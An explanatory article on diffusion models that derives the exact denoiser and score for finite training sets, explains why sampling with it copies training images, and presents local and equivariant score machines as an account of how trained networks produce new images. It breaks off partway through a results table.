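# Closed-form scores for diffusion models trained on finite datasets, and explanations of their creativity

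## How diffusion models learn and generate

A diffusion model is a machine-learning system that generates data, most often images, by starting from random noise and removing it in small steps. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues introduced the method in 2015, and Jonathan Ho, Ajay Jain and Pieter Abbeel developed an influential version in 2020. Many image and video generators now use it, and researchers also apply it to drug design, protein folding and text. The system's central component is a neural network that estimates what a noisy example looked like before the noise was added. The network learns to do this from a finite set of examples, but most of the images it helps produce are not in that set.

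### Adding noise and learning to remove it

Training starts from a clean example y, which for an image is the list of all its pixel values. The training procedure draws a random number for every pixel from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and adds it:

x = y + n, with n ~ N(0, σ²I)

The number σ is the noise level. In *Elucidating the Design Space of Diffusion-Based Generative Models*, Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2022) vary σ from 0.002 to 80 for image data with a standard deviation of 0.5. The noise is invisible at σ = 0.002, and at σ = 80 the noisy image is practically indistinguishable from pure noise.

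Many papers also shrink the example as they add noise, to keep the overall variance fixed. Hunt, Kamb and Ganguli (2026), in *An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models*, write the noisy image as √ᾱ·y + √(1−ᾱ)·η, where η is Gaussian noise of unit variance and ᾱ falls from 1 to 0. Dividing by √ᾱ gives y + ση with σ² = (1−ᾱ)/ᾱ, so the two conventions differ only in scale, and results carry over from one to the other.

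A denoiser D(x, σ) is a function that takes a noisy input and its noise level and returns an estimate of the clean example. Training adjusts the network's parameters to make the squared error small:

L(D; σ) = E_y E_n ‖D(y + n, σ) − y‖²

The double bars denote the length of the vector of pixel errors. The first E is an average over examples, and the second is an average over noise. One network usually handles all noise levels, so the full loss also averages over σ, with a chosen weight for each level. *A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models* (2026) explains that, in practice, training averages over the available data points y and draws new noise each time. The network therefore sees new noisy versions of a fixed set of images.

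For a given noisy image x, the guess with the smallest expected squared error is the average of the clean images that could have produced it, each weighted by its probability given x. The best denoiser outputs this average, which is called the posterior mean and written E[y | x]. Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, split a denoiser's error into two parts. One is the spread of the clean images compatible with x, which no denoiser can remove. The other is the squared distance between the denoiser's output and the posterior mean, which training can reduce. Even the best denoiser therefore has a loss above zero, and Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, make the same point for finite training sets. When there is little noise,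 few clean images are plausible, so their average looks sharp. As the noise increases, almost all of them become plausible, and Karras and colleagues show the best possible output fading towards the mean of the dataset.

### The score and Tweedie's formula

Let p(x; σ) be the probability density of noisy images at noise level σ. It is a blurred version of the density of clean images, and the blur grows with σ. The score is the gradient of the log density, ∇ₓ log p(x; σ). It has one entry per pixel and points towards more probable inputs. A density must integrate to one over all possible images, and nobody can compute the constant that ensures this for a flexible model of high-dimensional data. Working with the score avoids this problem because the constant vanishes when one takes the gradient of the logarithm.

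Tweedie's formula connects the score to denoising. Kadkhodaie and colleagues trace it to work by Robbins in 1956 and Miyasawa in 1961, and their derivation takes only a few lines. The noisy density is p(x; σ) = ∫ p(y) g(x − y) dy, where g is the Gaussian density of the noise. Differentiating its logarithm turns the score into an average over the clean images that could have produced x:

∇ₓ log p(x; σ) = E[∇ₓ log g(x − y) | x]

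For Gaussian noise the gradient inside the brackets is (y − x)/σ². Averaging replaces y with E[y | x], which is exactly what the best denoiser returns, so

score(x, σ) = (D(x, σ) − x)/σ²

Suppose a pixel has the value 0.9 at σ = 0.5 and the denoiser's estimate for it is 0.4. The score for that pixel is (0.4 − 0.9)/0.25 = −2, so lower values are more probable there. The formula can also be rearranged to get the estimate from the score, and *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes denoising as a step of size σ² along the score.

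A trained network only approximates the best denoiser, so the same formula gives an approximate score. Kadkhodaie and colleagues bound the resulting mismatch between the generated distribution and the target, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is at most the denoiser's excess squared error, divided by σ³ and summed over all noise levels. An error at low noise therefore adds far more to the bound than an equal error at high noise.

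### From noise to an image

Generation runs the noising process backwards. Song, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2020), in *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations*, showed that once the score is known at every noise level, a random process can turn noise back into data. They also derived a deterministic equation that gives the same distribution of images at each level. In the form that Karras and colleagues recommend, with the noise level itself as the clock, it reads

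dx/dσ = −σ · score(x, σ) = (x − D(x, σ))/σ

A sampler, the procedure that solves this equation, draws pure noise at the highest σ and then lowers σ in steps. The simplest kind of step, from σ to a smaller value σ′, gives

x′ = (σ′/σ) · x + (1 − σ′/σ) · D(x, σ)

At each step, the sampler mixes the current image with the denoiser's estimate. For the pixel above, a step from σ = 0.5 to σ = 0.4 keeps 80% of the current value, 0.9, and adds 20% of the estimate, 0.4, which gives 0.8. The sampler then applies the denoiser to the slightly cleaner image and repeats. A single step from high noise to σ = 0 would return the first estimate, a blur close to the dataset average. With smaller steps, the estimate sharpens as the noise falls, and coarse structure settles before fine detail.

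Generating an image takes a moderate number of steps. Karras and colleagues used 35 network evaluations per image on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of photographs 32 pixels wide. The deterministic equation can reduce the number of steps, for example from 1,000 to 10 (*Generative Models*, 2026).

Random samplers, which add fresh noise at each step, are still used. Karras and colleagues found that this noise can correct errors from earlier steps, but too much of it removes detail. The deterministic equation is much more useful for explaining what a network does, because the starting noise is its only source of randomness. Two models with the same denoiser turn the same noise into the same image. Researchers can therefore give the same noise to two networks, or to a network and a mathematical formula, and compare the results image by image instead of comparing averages over thousands of samples.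 Song and colleagues add that if the scores are estimated perfectly, the data distribution alone determines which image each starting noise produces.

Real networks come surprisingly close to this ideal. In *The Emergence of Reproducibility and Generalizability in Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) fed the same 10,000 noise samples to pairs of models and counted how often the two outputs scored above 0.6 on a similarity measure built to detect copied images. Diffusion models with different architectures and training procedures often produced nearly identical images. Generative adversarial networks and variational autoencoders, two older types of image generator, did not show this consistency.

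Kadkhodaie and colleagues trained two networks on non-overlapping sets of about 100,000 face photographs each. Starting from the same noise, the networks again produced nearly the same faces, which did not resemble the images in either training set. In one pair that they display, however, the two sampling paths split about halfway through and ended in different faces, so small differences between denoisers can sometimes grow during sampling.

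### The networks

The denoiser can be a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the whole image in each layer. The small filters give the network locality, meaning that each output pixel depends only or mainly on nearby input pixels. Using the same filters at every position also gives it translation equivariance, meaning that shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount, at least away from the image's edges.

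A UNet is a convolutional network that shrinks the image through encoder blocks and enlarges it again through decoder blocks, with shortcuts that carry fine detail from the encoder to the decoder. Shrinking the image widens the area of the input that can affect each output pixel. For images 80 pixels wide, Kadkhodaie and colleagues used a UNet in which this area was 92 pixels wide.

In a self-attention layer, each position in the image computes a weight for every other position and takes in a weighted mix of their contents. This lets distant parts of the image affect each other directly. Many UNets include such layers.

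A diffusion transformer splits the noisy image into small patches and passes them, as a sequence, through many layers of self-attention. These layers let an output pixel depend on parts of the image beyond its surroundings.

These designs differ a good deal in what they make easy to learn, so their agreement is more striking. Hunt and colleagues trained UNets and diffusion transformers on disjoint subsets of the same data and found that, early in training, all of them produced nearly identical images from the same noise. In *Filtered Posterior Mean Collections*, Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and Wood (2026) report that the denoisers' own outputs are consistent too. These results would be hard to explain by the quirks of a single architecture.

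### Population, training set and generalisation

The training images are a finite sample from an unknown distribution, the population. For example, 100,000 face photographs might be a sample of all the face photographs that could have been collected. The loss and the score each have two versions, depending on whether the average over y runs over the population or the training set. With the population average, the best denoiser gives the population score, and sampling with it would produce new faces in the right proportions. Training can only use the average over the training set, and the best denoiser then gives the exact score of those particular images.

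Agreement between models does not by itself show whether they copy their training images or produce new ones. Zhang and colleagues found that models trained on the same dataset agreed strongly both when it was very small and they copied its images, and when it was large and they produced new ones. The experiment with disjoint sets of faces is better evidence that models do more than copy, because two models that copied different photographs could not agree.

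Marion and Wu use "generalisation" to mean that a model has both novelty and fidelity, two properties that are often conflated. Novelty means that generated samples are not copies of training examples, and fidelity means that they follow the population distribution closely. A model that outputs pure noise has perfect novelty but no fidelity, while one that outputs its training images has high fidelity but no novelty.

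Other authors use "generalization" differently. Zhang and colleagues' "generalization score" is the share of generated images without a close match in the training set. It measures only novelty, so pure noise should score well. Kadkhodaie and colleagues use the term to mean that the learned denoiser no longer depends on which sample of the population it was trained on, and they treat image quality separately.

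Common measures of fidelity, by contrast, don't detect when a model copies its training images. The Fréchet inception distance, for example, compares summary features of generated and real images. Marion and Wu computed it against training images and against unseen test images, and the two values stayed almost equal even as the model went from producing new images to producing copies.

### The puzzle

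In ordinary prediction tasks, such as labelling photographs, a network can fit its training data perfectly and still do well on new cases. Marion and Wu argue that diffusion models cannot do both. On a finite training set, the loss has a known best solution, a weighted average of the training examples. Running the sampling equation with that solution produces a training image, so a network that minimised its loss completely would only reproduce its training data. Kamb and Ganguli (2025), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, conclude that any originality in the output must come from a failure to reach the training objective.

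A denoiser's failure to reach the best solution for its training data doesn't by itself explain why it generates plausible new images, since it can fail in many ways that produce only blur or noise. Networks can also copy their training data. Kadkhodaie and colleagues found that networks trained on up to 100 faces reproduced them almost exactly, while those trained on 1,000 generated distorted versions of them. Networks trained on 100,000 faces generated plausible new ones instead of copies, and two networks with no training images in common missed the best solution in nearly the same way.

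## The exact score of a finite dataset and why it copies

The best denoiser for a finite training set has an exact formula because blurring the set with noise gives a simple density. Pascal Vincent showed in 2011 that learning to denoise a set of examples amounts to learning the score of those examples blurred by Gaussian noise. Karras and colleagues give the full derivation for diffusion models, and several other groups have published equivalent formulas. Researchers call this denoiser and score exact, empirical, ideal or optimal.

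### Deriving the exact denoiser

Suppose the training set contains N examples, y₁ to y_N, and training uses each of them equally often. Adding noise to yᵢ produces a Gaussian cloud of inputs centred on yᵢ. The density of all noisy inputs is the average of these N clouds, which is a mixture of Gaussians:

p(x; σ) = (1/N) Σᵢ g(x − yᵢ)

Here g is again the Gaussian density of the noise. A noisy input x could have come from any of the clouds, so the training loss is an integral over x of

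(1/N) Σᵢ g(x − yᵢ) · ‖D(x, σ) − yᵢ‖²

The output D(x, σ) for one particular x appears only in the expression for that x, so one can minimise the expression separately at every x. It is a quadratic function of D(x, σ) with a single minimum, and setting its derivative to zero gives

D(x, σ) = Σᵢ wᵢ yᵢ, with wᵢ = g(x − yᵢ) / Σⱼ g(x − yⱼ)

The exact denoiser is therefore a weighted average of the training examples. The derivation places no restriction on the function D, but a network has a fixed architecture and a finite number of parameters, so it may be unable to represent the exact denoiser.

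The weight wᵢ is the posterior probability that x came from training example yᵢ. Each example has prior probability 1/N of being the source, and the probability density of x given the source yᵢ is g(x − yᵢ). Bayes' rule multiplies the two and divides by the total over all examples, so the factor 1/N cancels and leaves wᵢ. The exact denoiser is thus the posterior mean of the clean image if the training examples are the only possible clean images.

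Writing out the Gaussian density turns the weights into

wᵢ = exp(−‖x − yᵢ‖²/2σ²) / Σⱼ exp(−‖x − yⱼ‖²/2σ²)

This is a softmax, a function that converts a list of numbers into positive weights that add up to one. Here the numbers are negative squared distances divided by 2σ², so nearer examples get more weight, and the ratio between two examples' weights grows as the noise level σ falls. If one example's squared distance from x is smaller than another's by 2, its weight is 1.3 times as large at σ = 2 and about 55 times as large at σ = 0.5.

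Tweedie's formula then gives the exact score:

score(x, σ) = Σᵢ wᵢ (yᵢ − x)/σ²

Each training example pulls x towards itself with a force proportional to its distance and its posterior weight.

The same formula appears in flow matching, a closely related way to build image generators. Flow matching draws a straight line from a noise sample ε to an example y, with points x = (1 − t)ε + ty, and trains a network to predict the velocity along it as t goes from 0 to 1. Bertrand, Gagneux and colleagues (2025), in *On the Closed-Form of Flow Matching*, write the best possible velocity for a finite dataset as

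u(x, t) = Σᵢ λᵢ (yᵢ − x)/(1 − t)

where λᵢ is a softmax over −‖x − tyᵢ‖²/2(1 − t)². Dividing x by t gives y plus noise of level σ = (1 − t)/t, and substituting this σ into the diffusion formula yields exactly the weights λᵢ. The two methods therefore share one exact denoiser. As t approaches 1, the velocity points at the nearest training example and grows without limit, except at the examples themselves.

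The formula needs no training, but each evaluation compares x with every example. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 3,072 values each, so one evaluation takes about 150 million subtractions, and generating an image in 35 evaluations takes over 5 billion. Karras and colleagues consider the calculation feasible for small datasets. For a million colour images of 256 by 256 pixels, a single evaluation would take about 200 billion subtractions, so researchers have looked for faster approximations.

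### A dataset with two examples

The smallest interesting dataset consists of two one-pixel images with the values +1 and −1. The squared distances from x to the two examples differ by 4x, so the posterior weight of +1 is 1/(1 + exp(−2x/σ²)). Subtracting the weight of −1 gives the denoiser:

D(x, σ) = tanh(x/σ²)

For the input x = 0.3, the output is about 0.075 at σ = 2, 0.291 at σ = 1, 0.834 at σ = 0.5 and 1.000 at σ = 0.2. The input is nearer to +1 than to −1, but at σ = 2 that is weak evidence about its source, and the weight of +1 is only 0.54. At σ = 0.2, reaching 0.3 from −1 would take noise of 6.5 standard deviations, compared with 3.5 from +1, so the weight of −1 is about three in ten million.

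During generation x also moves. Starting from x = 0.3 at σ = 2, the simple sampling step from the previous section gives the following path:

| Noise level σ | Sample x | Posterior weight of +1 | Denoiser output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.300 | 0.537 | 0.075 |
| 1 | 0.187 | 0.593 | 0.185 |
| 0.5 | 0.186 | 0.816 | 0.632 |
| 0.2 | 0.454 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 0 | 1.000 | | |

The sample first drifts towards 0, the mean of the dataset, then turns towards +1 once σ falls below 1. Near zero, tanh(x/σ²) is approximately x/σ². When σ > 1, this is smaller than x, so the sampler shrinks x. When σ < 1, it is larger than x, so the sampler pushes x outwards.

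The denoiser's output always has the same sign as x, so the path never crosses zero. Every positive starting value ends at +1 and every negative one at −1. A path that starts at exactly 0 stays there, but random noise has zero probability of taking that value. If the two examples were drawn from a broad population, that population would also contain values such as 0.4, but sampling with the exact score would never generate them.

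### Why generation ends on a training example

Larger datasets behave the same way, which Kamb and Ganguli attribute to positive feedback. When x moves closer to an example, that example's posterior weight rises, so it pulls x more strongly and brings it closer still. Falling noise speeds this up because it sharpens the softmax even if x doesn't move. One example's weight soon approaches 1, and the others approach 0.

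The sampling equation reproduces the density of the noised data at every noise level σ. For a dataset of N examples, that density is a mixture of N Gaussians, one around each example. As σ goes to zero, each Gaussian shrinks to a point at its training example, so the sampler can only copy the training data, producing each example with probability 1/N. *Memorization and Regularization in Generative Diffusion Models* (2025) also attributes copying to this mixture structure.

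One can also follow a single path. Rewriting the sampling equation for x/σ gives d(x/σ)/dσ = −D(x, σ)/σ². Integrating from the starting level σ₀ down to σ gives

x(σ) = (σ/σ₀) · x(σ₀) + σ ∫ D(x(s), s)/s² ds

with the integral running from σ to σ₀. The first term is what remains of the starting noise, and it vanishes as σ goes to zero. The second is (1 − σ/σ₀) times an average of the denoiser's outputs along the path, and the factor 1/s² makes the outputs at the lowest noise levels dominate that average. At very low noise the exact denoiser returns the nearest training example, so x moves towards that example, which therefore stays the nearest. The limit is the example itself.

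This sketch leaves out inputs that stay exactly midway between examples, like x = 0 above. *How Do Flow Matching Models Memorize and Generalize in Sample Data Subspaces?* (2024) uses a similar integration to prove formally that, for flow matching, the possible endpoints are the training examples, apart from a finite set of exceptions.

The integral also explains why copying survives large errors early in sampling. *Elucidating Flow Matching ODE Dynamics with Respect to Data Geometries and Denoisers* (2024) corrupted the exact denoiser's outputs at intermediate steps with noise of standard deviation 10. This badly degraded the outputs, but the path still converged to a training image because the denoiser approached the exact one as the noise level fell to zero. An early error can change which training image the sampler reaches, but to avoid copying altogether, a network must also differ from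 the exact denoiser at low noise.

### When the weights collapse onto one example

With two examples, settling on a type of image is the same event as settling on a particular image, but with larger datasets the two are separate. In *Dynamical Regimes of Diffusion Models*, Biroli, Bonnaire and colleagues (2024) analysed generation with the exact score when the number of examples and the number of dimensions d are very large. They found three regimes. At first x moves almost at random. It then settles on a class of images, such as pandas or seashores, in a transition they call speciation. Later it settles on one training example, which they call collapse.

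Speciation depends on Λ, the variance of the data along the direction in which they vary most. This direction separates the two main classes. Noise hides the difference between the classes once its variance reaches Λ, so during the reverse process the classes separate at about σ² = Λ. In the two-point example Λ is 1, so the change occurs at σ = 1. Biroli and colleagues compare the transition to symmetry breaking in physics, as when a cooling magnet acquires a direction.

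They tested this prediction on UNets trained on two-class subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10, LSUN and two reduced versions of ImageNet. They paused generation, made two copies of the current noisy image and continued each copy with fresh random noise. If the copies end in the same class only half the time, the class was not yet determined at the pause. Λ ranged from about 3 to 61 across these datasets, but the curves showing how often the copies matched at each pause time nearly coincided when they rescaled time by the predicted speciation time.

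Collapse depends on whether one training example outweighs all the others combined. If x is a noisy version of y₁, then y₁ contributes about exp(−d/2) to the sum in the denominator of the posterior weights. Each of the other N − 1 examples typically contributes much less, but their total may be larger. Biroli and colleagues calculated that total with the random energy model, a simplified model of glass in which a system has a huge number of states with random energies. At high temperature the system spreads over many states, and below a critical temperature it freezes into the few with the lowest energy. Training examples correspond to the states, their squared distances from x to the energies, and copying to the frozen phase.

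A comparison of volumes leads to the same threshold. In high dimensions, nearly all noisy versions of one example lie at a distance close to σ√d from it, and they occupy a volume that grows with σ. While the N clouds are small, they fill only a fraction of the volume that noisy images from the population occupy. The clouds and the population start to look alike when the two volumes match. If the population is Gaussian with variance s² in every direction, one cloud has a volume proportional to σᵈ and the noisy population a volume proportional to (s² + σ²)^(d/2). Setting N times the first equal to the second gives the noise level at which collapse occurs:

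σ_C² = s²/(N^(2/d) − 1)

Above σ_C, the exact score agrees with the population score to leading order. Below it, the score pulls x towards a single training example.

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training examples in 3,072 dimensions. For a dataset of that size and dimension, the formula puts σ_C at about 12 times the standard deviation of the data, so the weights would collapse while the noise was still much stronger than the image. A thousand times more data would lower σ_C only to about 9 standard deviations. Lowering it to one standard deviation would take 2^(d/2) examples, or about 10⁴⁶². To delay collapse substantially, the dataset must grow exponentially with the dimension, which is a form of the curse of dimensionality.

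The exact weights also collapse early for real images, even though real images do not vary equally in every direction. Bertrand and colleagues added noise to known CIFAR-10 images and compared the exact velocity with the direction to the original image. The two nearly coincided before t = 0.2, which corresponds to σ = 4. They aligned much later on a two-dimensional toy dataset with the same number of examples. On another set of photographs, the alignment came earlier at higher resolutions.

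When the data distribution is unknown, Biroli and colleagues replace the two volumes with entropies estimated from the training set. They checked the predicted collapse times on UNets trained on 2,000 ImageNet images or 200 LSUN images. One check again used paired copies of a noisy image, this time recording whether both ended on the same training example. The other recorded the last time the nearest training example changed. The two measurements agreed well with each other and with the prediction. The datasets had to be this small because networks trained on more images could not represent the exact score's abrupt changes at low noise. The experiment therefore supports the theory for networks that copy, but gives little information about networks trained on large datasets.

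The original derivation used methods from theoretical physics, without a full mathematical proof. Hunt and colleagues have since derived an equivalent threshold under mild assumptions about the data. *Dynamical Regimes of Discrete Diffusion Models* (2026) finds the same three regimes, under the same criteria, in models of discrete data.

### An accurate score can still produce copies

The exact score is an estimate of the population score, and it improves as the dataset grows. A small average error in the score keeps the distribution of samples close to the population. Even so, *A Good Score Does not Lead to A Good Generative Model* (Li, Chen and Li, 2024) offers the exact score as a counterexample to the idea that a sufficiently accurate score makes a good image generator.

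They first proved that, with enough examples, the exact score has an arbitrarily small average error at all noise levels above a chosen minimum. The number of examples their bound requires grows exponentially with the dimension. They then proved that a sampler using the exact score and stopping at the minimum level returns training examples with a little Gaussian noise added. If it continues to zero noise, it returns the examples themselves. On CIFAR-10, the generated images looked like slightly noisy copies of training images. In a two-dimensional test, samples generated with the exact score clustered around the training points, while samples generated with the population score spread out between them.

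Li and colleagues point out that the two theorems are compatible because the sampler's output can be close to both the noisy population and the noisy training set. Where both theorems apply, those two distributions must also be close to each other. Even someone with the whole training set could not reliably tell whether an image was a noisy copy or a noisy new example. This is the regime above σ_C, where the clouds around the training examples overlap enough to cover the population. The copies become recognisable when the sampler removes the remaining noise. The counterexample shows that accuracy down to a fixed noise level does not prevent copying below that level. With realistic amounts of high-dimensional data, the exact score stops being accurate long before the image is clean.

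### What changes when the data have fewer dimensions

The figure of 10⁴⁶² examples comes from treating all 3,072 pixel values as independent. In photographs, neighbouring pixels are strongly related, and many researchers assume that natural images lie near a curved surface, or manifold, with far fewer dimensions than there are pixels. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Diffusion under the Manifold Hypothesis* (Achilli, Ambrogioni and colleagues, 2025) repeats the collapse analysis for artificial data of this kind, in which D hidden numbers determine all d visible ones.

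For a flat surface, the volume argument needs only a small change. Directions that leave the surface contain nothing but noise, so they contribute equally to both volumes and cancel. If the data have variance s² along each of the D remaining directions, the threshold becomes

σ_C² = s²/(N^(2/D) − 1)

The number of pixels no longer appears in the exponent. For curved surfaces, Achilli and colleagues had to solve the equations numerically, and they conclude that highly structured data avoid the curse of dimensionality there too. *Analysis of Diffusion Models for Manifold Data* (2025) finds that the timing of speciation similarly depends on the logarithm of the hidden dimension instead of the visible one.

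Collapse also looks more gradual in this setting. Achilli and colleagues found that training examples begin to attract nearby paths at an earlier "onset" time, while typical paths still pass them by. Each example's basin of attraction, the region from which paths lead to it, then grows until it captures typical paths at the collapse time. According to *Losing dimensions* (2024), when training data is scarce, a model's samples stop varying along one independent direction after another before the model copies outright. Samples can therefore be less varied than the population without being copies of single images.

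Achilli and colleagues also calculated the noise level at which a sampler that uses the exact score should stop to match the clean population as closely as possible. This level is below σ_C, inside the copying regime. A likely reason is that samples are still quite noisy at σ_C, and removing some of that noise improves the match more than the early effects of copying worsen it. Even at the best stopping point, the sampler produces training examples with noise added.

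How much the lower dimension helps depends on how clean the final image must be. With D = 20, about 1,000 examples bring σ_C down to s, the spread of the data along each direction. Bringing it down to a tenth of s takes about 10²⁰ examples, far more than any image collection holds. Hunt and colleagues point to extensive experiments in which the exact score failed to generalise on data of realistic dimension. So low-dimensional structure in the images is not enough to explain why trained networks produce novel images.

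## The view that locality and equivariance create new images

The exact denoiser compares the whole noisy image with every whole training image. Locality and translation equivariance restrict what a convolutional network can compute. Kamb and Ganguli argue that these two restrictions keep the network from learning the exact denoiser and largely determine what it learns instead. They derived the best denoiser that satisfies each restriction, generated images from the resulting formulas, and compared those images one by one with the outputs of trained networks.

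### The best denoiser under each constraint

An equivariant denoiser treats all shifted copies of an image alike, so training it on one image amounts to training it on every shifted copy. Kamb and Ganguli prove that the best equivariant denoiser is the exact denoiser of an enlarged dataset, which contains every training image in every shifted position:

D(x, σ) = Σᵢ Σₛ wᵢₛ Tₛyᵢ, with wᵢₛ ∝ exp(−‖x − Tₛyᵢ‖²/2σ²)

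Here Tₛ shifts an image by s, a horizontal and a vertical distance, and pixels that leave on one side return on the other. The symbol ∝ means that the weights are divided by their total so that they add up to one. An image of 32 by 32 pixels has 1,024 shifted versions, so CIFAR-10 grows from 50,000 images to 51.2 million. The larger dataset is still finite, so sampling with its exact denoiser ends on one of its members. Equivariance alone therefore yields only shifted copies of training images. The proof also covers other symmetries, such as the rotations that some diffusion models of molecules respect.

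Locality changes much more. Let Ω(p) be a square patch of P × P pixels centred on pixel p. Write x[p] for the value of that pixel and x[Ω(p)] for the contents of the patch. A local denoiser may use only x[Ω(p)] to compute its output at p. As in the derivation of the exact denoiser, one can minimise the loss separately for every possible input, but the input is now a noisy patch. The best output is the average clean value of pixel p given that patch:

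D(x, σ)[p] = Σᵢ wᵢ(p) · yᵢ[p], with wᵢ(p) ∝ exp(−‖x[Ω(p)] − yᵢ[Ω(p)]‖²/2σ²)

The formula differs from the exact denoiser only in using the squared distance over a patch instead of the whole image, so each pixel has its own posterior weights. The exact denoiser uses one set of N weights for the whole image, so all pixels move towards the same training example. Under locality, the weights for a pixel in the upper left may concentrate on one training image while those for a pixel in the lower right concentrate on another.

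Kamb and Ganguli call a sampler that uses this formula a local score machine. The positive feedback that pulls the exact denoiser towards one example still operates, but separately for each patch. Neighbouring pixels have nearly the same patch, so their weights tend to be similar. Pixels whose patches do not overlap do not affect each other within a single sampling step, although influence can spread between them over many steps.

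The local score machine compares each patch only with training patches at the same position. It can combine the eyes of one face with the mouth of another, but it cannot move an eye to a place where no training image has one. Adding equivariance removes this limit. The denoiser must then apply the same function to every patch, wherever the patch lies, so the best output also averages over positions:

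D(x, σ)[p] = Σᵢ Σ_q wᵢ,q(p) · yᵢ[q], with wᵢ,q(p) ∝ exp(−‖x[Ω(p)] − yᵢ[Ω(q)]‖²/2σ²)

The second sum runs over all pixel positions q. Each weight is now the probability that the noisy patch came from a particular position in a particular training image. This is the equivariant local score machine, and it can put any training patch anywhere in the new image. It also takes a lot of computation. For CIFAR-10, one evaluation compares each of 1,024 noisy patches with 51.2 million training patches, which makes about 52 billion comparisons.

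### Correcting for image borders

These formulas assume that images wrap around at the edges. Most convolutional networks pad the image with zeros, which breaks exact equivariance. A noisy pixel has zero probability of being exactly 0, so a block of exact zeros in a patch shows how far the patch extends past the border. The best denoiser can use this information. Kamb and Ganguli account for it by restricting the sum over q to positions whose patches overlap the border the same way as the patch around p.

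With 5 × 5 patches and images 32 pixels wide, a pixel well inside the image can match any of 784 positions in each training image. A pixel in the middle of the left edge can match only the 28 positions on that edge that are not near a corner, and a corner pixel can match only the same corner. Larger patches cross the border even when they are centered further inside the image. Once patches are 33 pixels wide, every patch crosses a vertical and a horizontal border, which fixes its position. The border-corrected equivariant machine is then identical to the local one.

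### What the formulas generate

With the exact denoiser, generation ends on a training image. Kamb and Ganguli prove a corresponding theorem for the local machines, with or without equivariance. If the sampling path and its rate of change both settle to finite limits as the noise vanishes, then in the final image

x[p] = the central pixel of the training patch closest to x[Ω(p)], for every pixel p

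In the proof, as σ goes to zero, the softmax for each pixel p puts all its weight on the closest training patch, so the denoiser's output at p becomes the central value of that patch. The sampling equation, dx/dσ = (x − D)/σ, divides the gap between the current value and this output by σ, so the rate of change can stay finite only if the gap shrinks to zero.

An image that meets this condition is called a patch mosaic. Each pixel takes a single value from the training patch closest to the patch around it, so the image is not made of whole tiles pasted side by side. The two patches need not match exactly. Small neighbourhoods therefore stay similar to the training data, while distant parts of the image can resemble different sources. Kamb and Ganguli note a resemblance to early texture synthesis methods, such as Efros and Leung's from 1999, which filled in a texture by copying pixels with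 similar surroundings.

### One black and one white training image

Kamb and Ganguli's simplest example has a training set of one all-black and one all-white image, 3 × 3 patches, and edges that wrap around. Let black be −1 and white be +1, and let S(p) be the sum of the nine noisy values in the patch around p. The squared distances from this patch to the black and the white training patch differ by 4S(p), so the local formula reduces to

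D(x, σ)[p] = tanh(S(p)/σ²)

This is the denoiser from the earlier one-pixel example with a patch sum in place of the single value. The exact denoiser has the same form but sums over all the pixels in the image, so it gives every pixel the same output and generates one of the two training images. Equivariance makes no difference here, because all the patches of a uniform image are alike.

As σ falls to zero, tanh(S(p)/σ²) approaches +1 where the patch sum is positive and −1 where it is negative. Each pixel in the final image therefore has the majority colour of its own 3 × 3 patch, counting the pixel itself.

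Vertical stripes satisfy this rule if each is at least two pixels wide, because each pixel then shares its colour with at least six of the nine pixels in its patch. In a stripe one pixel wide, each pixel shares its colour with only three, so the stripe violates the rule. A white square on black also violates it, because the patch around each corner pixel holds four white pixels and five black ones. If the square is at least four pixels wide, removing its four corner pixels makes the image satisfy the rule.

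Two training images can produce millions of mosaics, even counting only those made of vertical stripes. Let f(n) be the number of ways to divide a row of n pixels into stripes at least two pixels wide. If the last stripe is two pixels wide, there are f(n − 2) ways to divide the rest. If it is wider, shortening it by one pixel gives one of the f(n − 1) ways to divide a row of n − 1 pixels. So f(n) = f(n − 1) + f(n − 2), the rule for Fibonacci numbers, and f(32) = 1,346,269. The first stripe can be black or white, which gives 2,692,538 images of 32 by 32 pixels. Stripes that wrap around the edge, horizontal stripes and other shapes add many more.

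The sampler can reach each of these images. A vote among nine pixels cannot tie, so a small enough change to the pixel values doesn't change any majority. At low noise, any image close enough to a valid mosaic therefore moves towards it. Tracing these paths back to the start gives a region of starting noise that leads to that mosaic, and random noise falls in this region with positive probability.

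Kamb and Ganguli found that the rule can fail at a few pixels when sampling steps are too large, leaving those pixels in the minority colour of their patch. They expect trained networks to satisfy the rule only approximately.

### Setting the patch size

To test the theory, Kamb and Ganguli trained two kinds of network without self-attention. One was a small ResNet, a convolutional network with shortcuts that add a layer's input to its output. Each of its output pixels depends on at most a 17 × 17 area of the input. The other was a UNet in which this area is larger than the whole 32 × 32 image. They also left out normalisation layers, which could have carried information across the image.

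The formulas need a value for P, the patch width. To see how local the networks were, Kamb and Ganguli measured how strongly the output at the central pixel responds to a small change in each input pixel. The area of strong response is wide at high noise and shrinks to about 3 × 3 pixels at the end of generation. No single patch size fits this pattern, so they let P change with the noise level.

They chose the patch sizes by running each trained network on a separate set of inputs. At every sampling step, they compared the network's noise estimate with the formula's estimates for a range of patch sizes. They recorded the patch size whose estimate agreed best for each sample and took the median over samples. The selected size fell steadily during generation, reaching 3 × 3 for both networks in the final few steps. Early on, it was larger for the UNet than for the ResNet.

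The formulas use large patches to set the broad layout while the noise is strong, then smaller patches to fill in detail. In their conference poster, Kamb and Ganguli add that shrinking the patches prevents the formulas from copying whole images, because small patches have fewer dimensions and so remain hard to tell apart at lower noise.

### Predicting individual images

Once the patch sizes are set, the formulas predict one image for each starting noise. For each network and dataset, Kamb and Ganguli drew 100 starting noises and generated an image from each with both the network and the formula. They compared the two images by r², the share of the variation in the network's pixel values that the formula's image explains.

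The datasets were MNIST (handwritten digits), FashionMNIST (clothing), CIFAR-10 and CelebA (celebrity faces). The table gives the median r² over the 100 images for networks with zero padding.

| Network | Dataset | Equivariant local | Local | Exact denoiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | MNIST | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| ResNet | FashionMNIST | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.68 |
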